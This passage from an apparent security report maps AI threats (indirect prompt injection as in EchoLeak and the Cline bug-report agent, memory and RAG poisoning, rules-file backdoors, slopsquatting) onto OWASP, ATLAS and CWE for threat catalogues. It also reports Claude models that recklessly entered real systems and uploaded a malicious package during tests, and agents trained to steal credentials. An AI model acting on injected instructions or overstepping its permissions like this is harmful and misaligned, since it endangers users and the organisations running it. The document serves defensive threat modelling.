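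ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, became known in June 2025. Invisible instructions in an email told the agent to look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the victim's browser and company monitoring might show no trace of the request because it came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

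These cases justify an entry for disclosure through outputs, separate from prompt injection. The data leaves in the answer, through a link, an image or invisible characters, and the developer can block those routes regardless of what instructions the model received. Amazon, for example, stopped its Q for Business assistant from displaying links. The entry should also cover leaks that involve no attacker. In the typical case Infosecurity Magazine describes, a user accidentally enters personal data or passwords, which the system later shows to somebody else. Differential privacy in training would not help against EchoLeak, because Copilot took the information from files it could open at the time.

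### Poisoned memory and document stores

Many assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Many also search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If an attacker's text gets into the notes or the documents, it can remain available to the assistant in later conversations.

Suppose a firm's purchasing assistant reads an email, apparently from a supplier, that gives a new bank account and asks the assistant to remember it. The assistant saves a note. An employee finds the email suspicious and deletes it the same afternoon, but the note stays. Three weeks later, somebody asks the assistant to prepare the supplier's payment, and it fills in the attacker's account number, although that day's emails contain nothing suspicious.

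All employees may be able to plant text in a firm's document store, and so may the public if the firm archives messages from its web form. A false account number on a page headed "supplier details" is enough for an attack, and a filter that looks for instructions will let it pass because it contains none.

This attack resembles data poisoning but doesn't change the model's parameters, so a team can undo it by finding and deleting the false record. Finding it is much easier if the system logs where each note or document came from and when. The entry's controls can also include limiting who may write to the store and requiring a human check before the assistant changes anything as important as payment details.

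OWASP's list of risks for agents includes this threat as "Memory & Context Poisoning", as FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows. OWASP's list for language models now treats persistence in memory as part of prompt injection, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* lists memory and RAG poisoning among five areas to watch, but HiddenLayer sells AI security, so its selection is not neutral. These sources are enough to justify an entry, but a team should find a documented case before it writes "seen in practice".

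### Misuse of an agent's tools

An injected instruction can do far more damage when the model can act on it. OWASP calls the underlying problem excessive agency and traces it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. An assistant that only has to summarise one person's mail has too much functionality if it can also send messages, too many permissions if it can open every mailbox in the firm, and too much autonomy if it sends messages without the user's approval.

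An attack in February 2026 on Cline, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, shows how attackers can use an AI agent to break into a company. Cline's developers had set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude and could run commands on the machine it ran on. Cline acknowledged in its *Post-mortem* that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so give the agent text to read.

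Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and explains in *Clinejection* how an attacker could use it. The title of each bug report went straight into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and that asked the agent to install a helper package first. In every test on a copy of the project, the agent installed the package, which could then run any code Khan had put in it.

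The agent's machine had no permission to publish Cline's software or change its source code. But it shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the process that built a new version every night. That process held the publishing tokens (digital keys). An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk so that GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered files that the nightly build would load.

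Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 and got no answer to several messages. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when Cline replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the still-valid token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of computers may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times.

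Cline itself confirmed the unauthorised release, so there is no doubt that an attack took place. The evidence that it began with prompt injection is good but indirect:

- Cline names the flaw in the bug-report agent as the cause, without showing the malicious report.
- Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the agent the most obvious way in and only presumes that the same person made the February release.
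- *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the same method to steal the credentials.
- AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* keeps the word "reportedly", and the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) attributes the release to a compromised token.

A team can cite the case as a confirmed attack in which the attacker probably got in through prompt injection. Cline calls the damage low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody changed Cline's own code. The damage was low only by luck, since the attacker could have used the same token to distribute much more harmful software.

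The most useful control, removing the agent's ability to run commands, would have been easy to apply. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, but it does not need to run commands. Khan recommended this control, and Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only.

Other attackers are trying indirect injection. In late April 2026, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported that attackers had hidden instructions in web pages, documents and emails to attack AI systems in regular use. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) lists stolen data and credentials among the results. The catalogue can therefore label its entry on indirect prompt injection "seen in practice", ideally citing the two companies' own findings.

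### The AI supply chain

An organisation that builds on AI depends on many parts made by others. HiddenLayer's list includes models, configuration files, plugins, tool servers and workflow files. Few of these appear in an ordinary asset inventory, so the team has to add them before it can assess the threat. The new entries fit under ENISA's 2021 threat "compromise of components". Boutemeur and colleagues give three examples that need more explanation than the annual report provides.

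Public hosting sites offer models for download, and some model file formats can contain program code as well as parameters. The code runs when somebody loads the file, so a file with malicious code can do harm before anyone uses the model. Such a file is malware, and the remedies differ from those for a model that a supplier has trained to misbehave. A team can insist on formats that store only numbers, and load unfamiliar files on an isolated machine.

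The Rules File Backdoor is a form of indirect prompt injection aimed at programmers. Coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read a configuration file with the project's conventions, for example how to name things or which libraries to use. An attacker who adds an instruction to this file can influence everything the assistant writes for the project. The instruction might make the assistant weaken the password check in every login page. Programmers who trust the assistant have little reason to suspect a text file that somebody copied from another project months ago. Teams should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code.

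Slopsquatting exploits a language model's mistakes. Programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download by name. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names in a public package directory, upload malicious code under it and wait for programmers to install it.

The attack is worthwhile only if models repeatedly invent the same package name. If an assistant gives the same false package name in one out of every 2,000 answers to a common question, and 100,000 programmers ask that question, 50 of them will see the name. An attacker who has registered it needs only one of the 50 to install the package without checking. Organisations can allow only packages from an approved list, which also stops agents from installing unlisted packages on their own.

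The best evidence Boutemeur and colleagues give of real attacks on AI products is a more conventional campaign in late 2024, in which attackers took over several companies' Chrome extensions, notably ones that offered AI functions. Catalogue entries for the Rules File Backdoor and slopsquatting should read "technique described, no public case found" until a search finds one.

### Harm without an attacker

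In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and given too little weight to signs that the systems were real.

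These incidents are hard to place in ENISA's eight categories because no outsider attacked anything. They could reasonably go in either of two existing categories or in a new one.

"Unintentional damage" fits because nobody at Anthropic wanted to harm the owners of those systems, and a wrongly configured network is a familiar human error. Filing the incidents here would lead an assessor to check that test machines can't reach the internet, which is a sensible control. But it would leave out the model's part in the incidents, since most programs would have done nothing remarkable with an unintended internet connection.

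The behaviour could be classed under "failures or malfunctions" because a model works only partly if it carries out its task but disregards evidence that the target is real. Anthropic itself judged the behaviour to be misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended. But ENISA's examples for this category include shortages of computing power, so an assessor who goes through it will think of systems that stop, while these models were, if anything, too effective.

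A new category would prompt assessors to consider what an agent might do with its permissions when nobody is attacking it, which neither existing heading does. OWASP's list for agents includes "rogue agents", which NeuralTrust, a security vendor, counts among the risks that ordinary language-model applications don't have. But a category with a single entry would break compatibility with ENISA's scheme, which the agency is already revising. The word "rogue" also suggests a motive that an assessor cannot establish.

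Two entries in the existing categories seem best. The models' behaviour would have harmed no outsider if the network had been properly isolated, and the open connection would have done little damage if the models had stopped at the first sign of a real system. Different people are responsible for these two safeguards. The network mistake belongs under "unintentional damage". The models' behaviour belongs under "failures or malfunctions", with a title that assessors will notice, such as "agent takes harmful actions that nobody requested".

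Few organisations test models by having them break into networks, but the second entry applies to any agent with real permissions. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder may delete signed contracts because they look like duplicates. The controls are largely those for tool misuse: fewer permissions, human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a way to stop the agent mid-task. Because ENISA's annual reports leave out accidents, a team has to look for examples elsewhere, such as in the AI Incident Database.

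### What the two OWASP lists cover

OWASP maintains one list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. The 2026 edition of the language-model list appeared in early August. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts worked on it and that the work included research on thousands of real incidents. The current agent list is also titled 2026, but OWASP published it on 9 December 2025.

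The table arranges the headings of both lists by threat. The names and order of the language-model risks come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The agent headings that FINOS does not show come from Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, Straiker's *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI* and NeuralTrust. The pairings are approximate because some headings cover several threats.

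| Threat | Language-model list (rank) | Agent list (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack (01) |
| Misuse of tools and permissions | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse (02), identity and privilege abuse (03), unexpected code execution (05) |
| Disclosure through outputs | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8), improper output handling (10) | No heading of its own |
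| Poisoned memory or documents | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9), partly prompt injection (1) | Memory and context poisoning (06) |
| Supply chain | Supply chain risks (4) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (04) |
| Poisoned training data or model | Data and model poisoning (5) | No heading of its own |
| Excessive use and cost | Unbounded consumption (6) | No heading of its own |
| Errors that people believe | Misinformation (7) | Human-agent trust exploitation (09) |
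| Errors that spread between agents | No heading of its own | Insecure communication between agents (07), cascading failures (08) |
| Harm without an attacker | Partly excessive agency (3) and misinformation (7) | Rogue agents (10), partly cascading failures (08) |

The language-model list is the better starting point for a chatbot that only answers questions, because it has more about what the system might reveal. A team whose model can use tools needs both lists. The agent list splits excessive agency into several threats with different controls. This would have helped with Cline, where the agent could run code it did not need and the attacker then reached publishing tokens. The list also covers systems in which several agents work together. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions a case in which one agent's false belief spread through whole workflows.

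Neither list replaces the entries on conventional machine learning. They have no heading for attacks such as wearing a wig to fool a face recognition system, and model extraction appears only as one possible result of unbounded consumption.

OWASP does not order its language-model list by frequency. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the top ten if OWASP counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases become public. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare, or if victims recorded a data leak without learning that an injected instruction had caused it.

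Commentators also disagree about where the experts' votes match the incidents. Invicti says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry where the two fully agree. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, says the match is clearest for excessive agency. A team should check the list's own account of the data before quoting either claim.

References to the lists need the edition as well as the number, because "OWASP LLM06" alone could mean any of three threats. It meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and it now means unbounded consumption.

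## How do AI weaknesses map onto existing security taxonomies?

Attacks on AI usually have a close match in taxonomies of attacker behaviour but a poor one in taxonomies of software flaws. CWE, the main public list of software and hardware weaknesses, contains 956. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains CWE, places only four of these in its AI-specific group, and none of them covers poisoned training data. Links to several taxonomies still help a team find attack descriptions, controls and known flaws, provided that each link includes a note on how well it fits.

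### What each scheme records

MITRE maintains or helps to run five relevant schemes. The payroll application, whose search box passed visitors' commands straight to the database, shows how they differ.

| Scheme | What one record describes | In the payroll example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | A technique attackers use against organisations | Exploiting an application that is open to the internet | 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business IT |
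| ATLAS | A technique attackers use against AI systems | None, as the application contains no AI | 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in November 2025 |
| CAPEC | A pattern of attack that works wherever a certain kind of flaw exists | Typing database commands into a form field | 559 patterns |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Letting input reach a database as a command | 956 weaknesses |
| CVE | One vulnerability in a particular product | The search box in version 4.2 | More than 295,000 records |

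The ATT&CK figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) are for version 20, released on 13 October 2026. CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The CAPEC and CVE counts come from a dataset described in *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026), and the CVE register will have grown since.

ATLAS changes quickly, so any link to it needs a version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques for version 5.0.0 in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 for version 5.1.0 in November. Cunningham's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) mentions more techniques, mitigations and case studies from a project with industry.

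Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also had a "technique maturity" field, which grades the evidence that a technique works. A team can copy the grade into its catalogue entries, but the labels are easy to misread. MITRE uses "feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" is a separate level. An attack that the catalogue describes as "demonstrated by researchers" may therefore be only "feasible" in ATLAS.

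### Attackers' techniques

Both ATT&CK and ATLAS sort techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network or stealing data. ATT&CK is usually enough for attacks that use AI as a tool. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to classify real AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic had investigated over the previous year.

For attacks on AI, a team should start with ATLAS but also check ATT&CK, because the two overlap. Version 20 of ATT&CK added "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques. An earlier text, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, already mentions attackers who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents. This appears as one use of an older technique for concealing content, so someone who looks only for a heading called "prompt injection" will miss it.

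Real attacks can also combine techniques from both schemes. In the Cline case, giving instructions to an AI agent through a bug report would be an ATLAS technique, while tampering with the build cache and stealing a publishing token are ordinary ATT&CK techniques. An entry that linked only to ATLAS would leave out how the attacker got from the bug report to the published software.

### The four AI weaknesses in CWE

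MITRE added a view of AI-related weaknesses to CWE in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17, of which these four are specific to AI:

| Number | The product's weakness | Catalogue entry it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It recognises images, sounds or similar inputs automatically, but does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it | Evasion |
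| CWE-1426 | It uses the output of generative AI without checking it sufficiently against security, content or privacy rules | Disclosure through outputs, misuse of tools |
| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling users' input from the developer's instructions | Prompt injection |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Failure or malfunction |

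The oldest of these is CWE-1039, which MITRE revised substantially in April 2025. Cisco dates CWE-1426 to version 4.15, released in July 2024. Praetorian, a security company, submitted CWE-1427, which appeared in November 2024. Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses to CWE, but MITRE's comparison with the previous version shows that none were added to or removed from the AI-specific group.

The other 13 weaknesses in the view are common in all kinds of software, but several cover threats that sound new. MITRE lists "excessive agency", OWASP's term for an agent with too much power, as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges. CWE-502, loading untrusted data that can end up running as code, covers downloaded model files that contain malicious code. CWE-918 is server-side request forgery, the flaw that ENISA wrongly reported in ChatGPT.

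A team should read an entry's notes before linking to it. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection, but its notes say that a different weakness may be the root cause when the text comes from a third party that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. The notes say the same of jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules. The entry is therefore a good match for a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules, but a doubtful one for EchoLeak, where the instructions arrived in a stranger's email.

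MITRE's suggested controls for CWE-1427 also need care, because MITRE rates the cleaning of user input as highly effective without limiting that rating to input with a fixed format. Its example is a program that takes two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, which the program can block by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. An assistant that reads email can't restrict its input this way.

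In a second example, the developer has put a secret token in the model's instructions. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction never to reveal the token, and says this significantly reduces the risk. It then suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions. Only the second remedy still works if the model fails to follow its instructions, so that is the one to copy into a catalogue entry.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

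Flaws in AI products receive CVE numbers too. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and some of these authorities are vendors that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025, and MITRE cites it in the AI view.

A record reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming service from Amazon. An attacker could plant text that the service's agent would repeat to the user, and the way the service handled that text could let the attacker run commands in the user's workspace. Amazon itself assigned the flaw a CVE number, although it had already fixed the service and customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak, another flaw in a hosted service, also received a CVE number. An AI flaw can therefore receive one even if there is no patch to download.

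The spam filter attack would probably not get a CVE number, because it results from the provider's decision to learn from anyone's reports, and there is no faulty product version for other firms to look up. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor concerns a way of training models, so it doesn't fit a product register either. A threat without any CVE numbers can still be serious, and a team should not leave it out of its catalogue for that reason.

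Counts of CVE records are a poor guide to prompt injection too. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. The newest is a GitLab flaw from October 2026 that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. Other prompt injection flaws may be filed under different weakness types, since the databases that list EchoLeak disagree about its type. A team that watches for new flaws should search for the names of its AI products as well as CWE-1427.

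### A crosswalk for eight threats

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one taxonomy to those of another. The one below takes its threats from ENISA's 2020 list, except for prompt injection in the last row, which that list does not include. "Broader" means the linked heading covers more than the threat in the first column, and "narrower" means it covers only part of that threat. The ratings are judgements based on the published definitions. ATLAS numbers begin with "AML.", and a team should check them against the current version.

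| Threat | NIST class | ATLAS technique | CWE entry | OWASP language-model list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning (013): exact | Poison training data (T0020): exact | Absent | Data and model poisoning (5): broader |
| Backdoor attack on training data | Backdoor poisoning (023): exact | Poison training data (T0020): broader | Absent | Data and model poisoning (5): broader |
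| Model poisoning by swapping the file | Model poisoning (011, 026, 051): broader | Manipulate AI model (T0018): broader | Download of code without integrity check (494): narrower | Data and model poisoning (5): broader |
| Adversarial examples | Evasion (022): broader | Evade AI model (T0015): broader | Adversarial input (1039): broader | Absent |
| Model disclosure | Model extraction (031): narrower | Extract AI model (T0024.002): narrower | Exposure of sensitive information (200): broader | Absent |
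| "Elevation-of-Privilege" (learning parameters or training records from a model) | Membership inference (033): narrower | Infer training data membership (T0024.000): narrower | Exposure through data queries (202): broader | Sensitive information disclosure (2): broader |
| Lack of sufficient representation in data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection: exact | LLM prompt injection (T0051): exact | Input used for prompting (1427): narrower | Prompt injection (1): broader |

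NIST and ATLAS fit best because they also describe attacks. The CWE column has no exact links. ENISA's entry for unrepresentative data has no match in any other scheme, since the problem is usually an accident and the other schemes deal with attackers or software flaws.

The four ratings cannot express every relationship. For example, model extraction and OWASP's "unbounded consumption" partly overlap, but neither contains the other. The rating in the table is "absent" because an assessor would be unlikely to look under that heading. MITRE added an "overlaps" relationship to CWE 5.0 for weaknesses that partly coincide, and a team could use the same word as a fifth rating.

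### Why so many links are imperfect

The schemes describe different things. Data poisoning is an attack, while a CWE entry describes a flaw in a product. MITRE acknowledges in its AI view that common attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses that permit them. Even the best possible CWE match for data poisoning would have a different title, perhaps "training on data from unverified sources", and would cover only some cases. In the spam filter example, the provider could have verified every account and still trained on the false reports.

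One threat can also exploit several weaknesses. Amazon filed the Kiro flaw under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, which covers operating system command injection. Both apply, because the attacker needed the model to repeat the planted text and the service to mishandle it. According to the record, the attack worked with particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2, so the danger depended partly on model behaviour that a reviewer could not have seen in the service's code.

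A poisoned model may contain no faulty code. CWE-511 covers logic and time bombs, meaning code that does harm once a certain date arrives or some other condition is met. The agents in *SilentCall* that began to steal credentials in 2026 behaved this way, but their developers had trained the behaviour into the parameters, so a programmer who searched the software for a line that checks the date would not find one.

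CWE could fill this gap with an entry for poisoned models. MITRE says that it defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data, and CWE version 5.0 has made room for AI-specific phases of a product's life. Until such an entry exists, marking the mapping "absent" in a catalogue is more useful than linking to the time bomb entry, which would lead a programmer to inspect code.

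### Langflow: an ordinary flaw in an AI product

ENISA's 2025 annual report mentions Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which had a serious flaw that fits easily into existing categories. Langflow checked whether Python code submitted by users was valid. To check a function, it had Python define the function, which runs certain parts of it. Langflow also accepted these requests without a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it.

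This attack used CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow that fits two long-established weakness categories, code injection (CWE-94) and missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306). It did not involve a model, training data or prompts. The remedies are also familiar and are to install the corrected version, require a login and keep the server off the public internet. BSI's entry on software vulnerabilities is enough for the catalogue, as long as Langflow is on the asset list.

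A quick test of whether an attack needs a new entry is to ask whether it would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model. The Langflow attack would, so it doesn't need one. EchoLeak would fail, because an ordinary mail program doesn't carry out requests it finds in an email.

### What mapping studies have found

Researchers who classify reported flaws in AI software mostly find familiar weaknesses. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analyses GitHub security advisories for software that uses language models and counts 99 CWE weakness types. Among the advisories that refer to language models, command injection (CWE-77) appears 11 times, operating-system command injection and unsafe loading of data 9 times each, and code injection 8 times. The study finds no implementation weakness specific to language models.

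That is good evidence about program code and supports treating flaws like Langflow's as ordinary vulnerabilities, but it is weaker evidence that AI brings no new weaknesses. Advisories report faults that a maintainer can fix in a package, so they would rarely include poisoned training data. Classifying faults by CWE number also cannot reveal a weakness that CWE doesn't list.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers. The researchers matched complaints on Reddit and GitHub to CWE and recorded 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. One Reddit post described an interface open to outsiders, a disabled sandbox (the isolation that limits what a program can touch), passwords stored in plain text and poor logging. For each problem, the researchers chose the most specific weakness that the evidence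 supported. They also used the AI Vulnerability Database's taxonomy, because CWE was made for traditional software.

Links from flaws to attackers' techniques are less reliable. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which covers vulnerabilities in general, explains that even expert analysts disagree, because a CVE record describes a flaw while a technique describes what an attacker does with it. In the study, a language model's labels for vulnerabilities scored only about 0.39 for agreement with the analysts' labels, where 1 is complete agreement. Adding 100 to 984 vulnerabilities labelled this way to a classifier's training data did not reliably improve it, and adding 984 made it worse at covering rare techniques.

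A better model might match these analysts more often, but it can't remove disagreements among them. A language model can suggest links for a catalogue, and a person should then compare the two definitions. Links in published crosswalks need the same check. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal website, links the 2025 OWASP list to ATLAS and ATT&CK and states that it derived some of its detailed links from keywords.

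MITRE's own chain of links has large gaps. As *SMSI* (2026) explains, it runs from CWE to CAPEC and from there to ATT&CK, so that in theory a team could start with a weakness and arrive at the techniques that exploit it. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities* reports how many records in its dataset had a connection to ATT&CK:

| Type of record | Connected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEC attack patterns | 177 | 559 | 32 per cent |
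| CWE weaknesses | 117 | 934 | 13 per cent |
| CVE vulnerabilities | 685 | 295,604 | 0.2 per cent |

The last figure probably overstates the problem, because many CVE records name a CWE weakness themselves, as the Kiro record does. But seven out of eight weaknesses still don't map to any technique. Experts can do better by linking vulnerabilities directly to techniques. *SMSI* uses one such set, which has 806 links for 419 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, or nearly two per vulnerability. A catalogue's link field should therefore accept more than one value.

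Links can also mislead when a team chains them. Data poisoning links to OWASP's broader "data and model poisoning", which also covers NIST's model poisoning. Following both links would connect false spam reports to a swapped model file, and an assessor might then check the file's checksum but not the reports. A team can safely chain two exact links, but a broader link followed by a narrower one doesn't show that the first and last entries are related.

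### One taxonomy or several?

A single taxonomy for AI would spare teams this work. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) presents one that combines security with safety. The report criticises ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems of cooperating agents. It also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones and prescribes no controls, so organisations have to combine it with other frameworks.

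Some of this criticism is too harsh. MITRE added techniques for agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report, and version 5.1.0 of ATLAS lists 32 mitigations, though it doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Relying on documented attacks makes ATLAS less useful to a team that wants to prepare for new ones, but it also makes ATLAS a good source of evidence. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in having its own framework.

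The better argument for separate schemes is that people use them for different jobs. A programmer fixing the payroll search box needs the weakness, an administrator checking whether version 4.2 is installed needs the CVE number, and whoever monitors the network needs the attack technique. A merged taxonomy would still need a separate section for each, and the links between sections would fail for the same reasons as before.

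Using several schemes takes more maintenance, though. The OWASP *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 risks to 25 frameworks, so there are 1,275 pairs to consider, and a new edition of any framework means rechecking 51 of them. CWE 5.0 alone made major changes to 1,179 entries and introduced a new data format that can break programs written for the old one. MITRE is publishing version 4.21 alongside it for organisations that need more time.

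An organisation's own catalogue needs far fewer links. With 15 AI entries and four outside schemes, there are 60 pairs to check, and several will be marked "absent". That is a reasonable amount of work for keeping the schemes separate, which lets the team keep its own threat names and replace a link when an outside scheme changes, without rewriting the entry.

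## How does a team write the new entries and keep them current?

Writing the new entries takes seven steps:

1. List the AI systems' assets by lifecycle stage.
2. Collect candidate threats from published lists and from the assets themselves.
3. Compare each candidate with the existing catalogue, then widen an existing entry, add a sub-entry or create a new one.
4. Check which legal duties mention the threat.
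5. Write the entry from a template.
6. Link it to other taxonomies.
7. Give it an owner and a list of events that call for a review.

For example, a hypothetical bank uses a model to score every card payment for fraud risk and retrains it each month on customers' reports. The bank also has a support agent, built on a supplier's language model, that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The bank's existing threat catalogue is BSI's list of 47 elementary threats.

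### What the bank has to protect

The stages in this inventory come from ENISA's 2020 lifecycle, without those that don't matter here.

| Stage | Card-fraud model | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Payment records, customer reports, the online form and phone line for reports | Incoming email and attachments |
| Data pre-processing | The rule that turns reports into labels | Code that turns emails into text for the prompt |
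| Model training | Training data, parameters, test payments | None at the bank, because the supplier trains the model |
| Model deployment | Model file, score above which the bank blocks a payment | Standing instructions, refund tool, login credentials, customer records |
| Model maintenance | Retraining schedule, older versions of the model, logs | Saved notes, logs, the supplier's current model version |

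The labelling rule is the easiest of these to overlook. Customers report only the payments they dispute, so the bank labels a payment genuine if nobody has disputed it by the day of retraining. This rule determines what the model learns, but it is only a few lines in a data-preparation script and would probably not appear in an ordinary IT inventory.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires an inventory to also include the connections between assets. So the bank should record that the labels depend on the online form and the phone line.

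### Candidates from published lists

The bank can start with the six threats ENISA listed in 2021 for the card-fraud model and OWASP's two lists for the support agent, then look up variants in NIST's taxonomy. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* is also useful because it pairs attacks with the measures Microsoft uses against them in its own products.

A newer source is ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to threats against AI systems published on 14 October (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to IsecT's outline, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including the consequences of an attack and ways to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to assets and lifecycle stages, so a team can compare it with its own inventory line by line.

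IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. ENISA's 2020 list fills part of that gap, but only in general terms, and no published list can include the bank's labelling rule.

### STRIDE-AI: starting from how assets fail

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), proposed a method that starts from the assets instead of a list of attacks. They adapted STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft for finding threats to software. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each type of threat violates one security property, as tampering violates integrity.

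*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) combines this checklist with failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to work out how each part of a machine can fail and what would follow. One thing can have several failure modes, according to *STRIDE AI*, a set of teaching slides from Khalifa University. A team takes one asset and describes the ways it could fail. For each failure, the team identifies the security property it would violate and looks for the threat that could cause it.

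This is a simplified version for the bank's customer reports:

| STRIDE threat | Property | How the reports could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Somebody who has taken over a customer's account sends reports in the customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Fraudsters manipulate which payments customers dispute |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | After retraining, nobody can show which report led to which label |
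| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Reports reveal where customers shop, including pharmacies and clinics |
| Denial of service | Availability | The online form and phone line stop working, so no reports arrive |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A call-centre employee who may only record reports can also change labels |

The availability row contains a threat that the bank would probably not have found in a list. Suppose customers usually report 2,000 fraudulent payments a month, 500 of them in the last week before retraining. If the form and phone line fail during that week, those 500 payments enter the training data labelled as genuine. An assessor working from an ordinary entry on outages would ask how soon the form will work again, but wouldn't think to postpone the retraining, which is the control that matters here.

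The method takes time because the bank's inventory has about 20 assets and there are six questions to answer about each, or about 120 in all. The bank could begin with the assets that outsiders can influence, such as customer reports and incoming email.

STRIDE-AI is also less independent of the published lists than it appears. Damiani was a member of the working group behind ENISA's 2020 landscape, which also starts from assets. His involvement may explain ENISA's oddly named "Elevation-of-Privilege" row. Mauri and Damiani's repository of supporting material lists only one case study, which is little evidence for judging the method. A team can run a simple test by working through one asset before reading any list, then counting how many of the threats it found are missing from the lists.

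### Widen, add or create?

A threat needs its own entry when its asset, attack route or control differs from those in the nearest existing entry. Otherwise, the team only has to add an example or another affected asset to the existing entry.

A difference should justify a new entry only if it changes what somebody has to do. Otherwise the test would produce far too many entries, because a model is always a different asset from a file server. If a thief steals a bank laptop with a model on it, the model is a new kind of asset, but the bank still needs disk encryption and a locked door.

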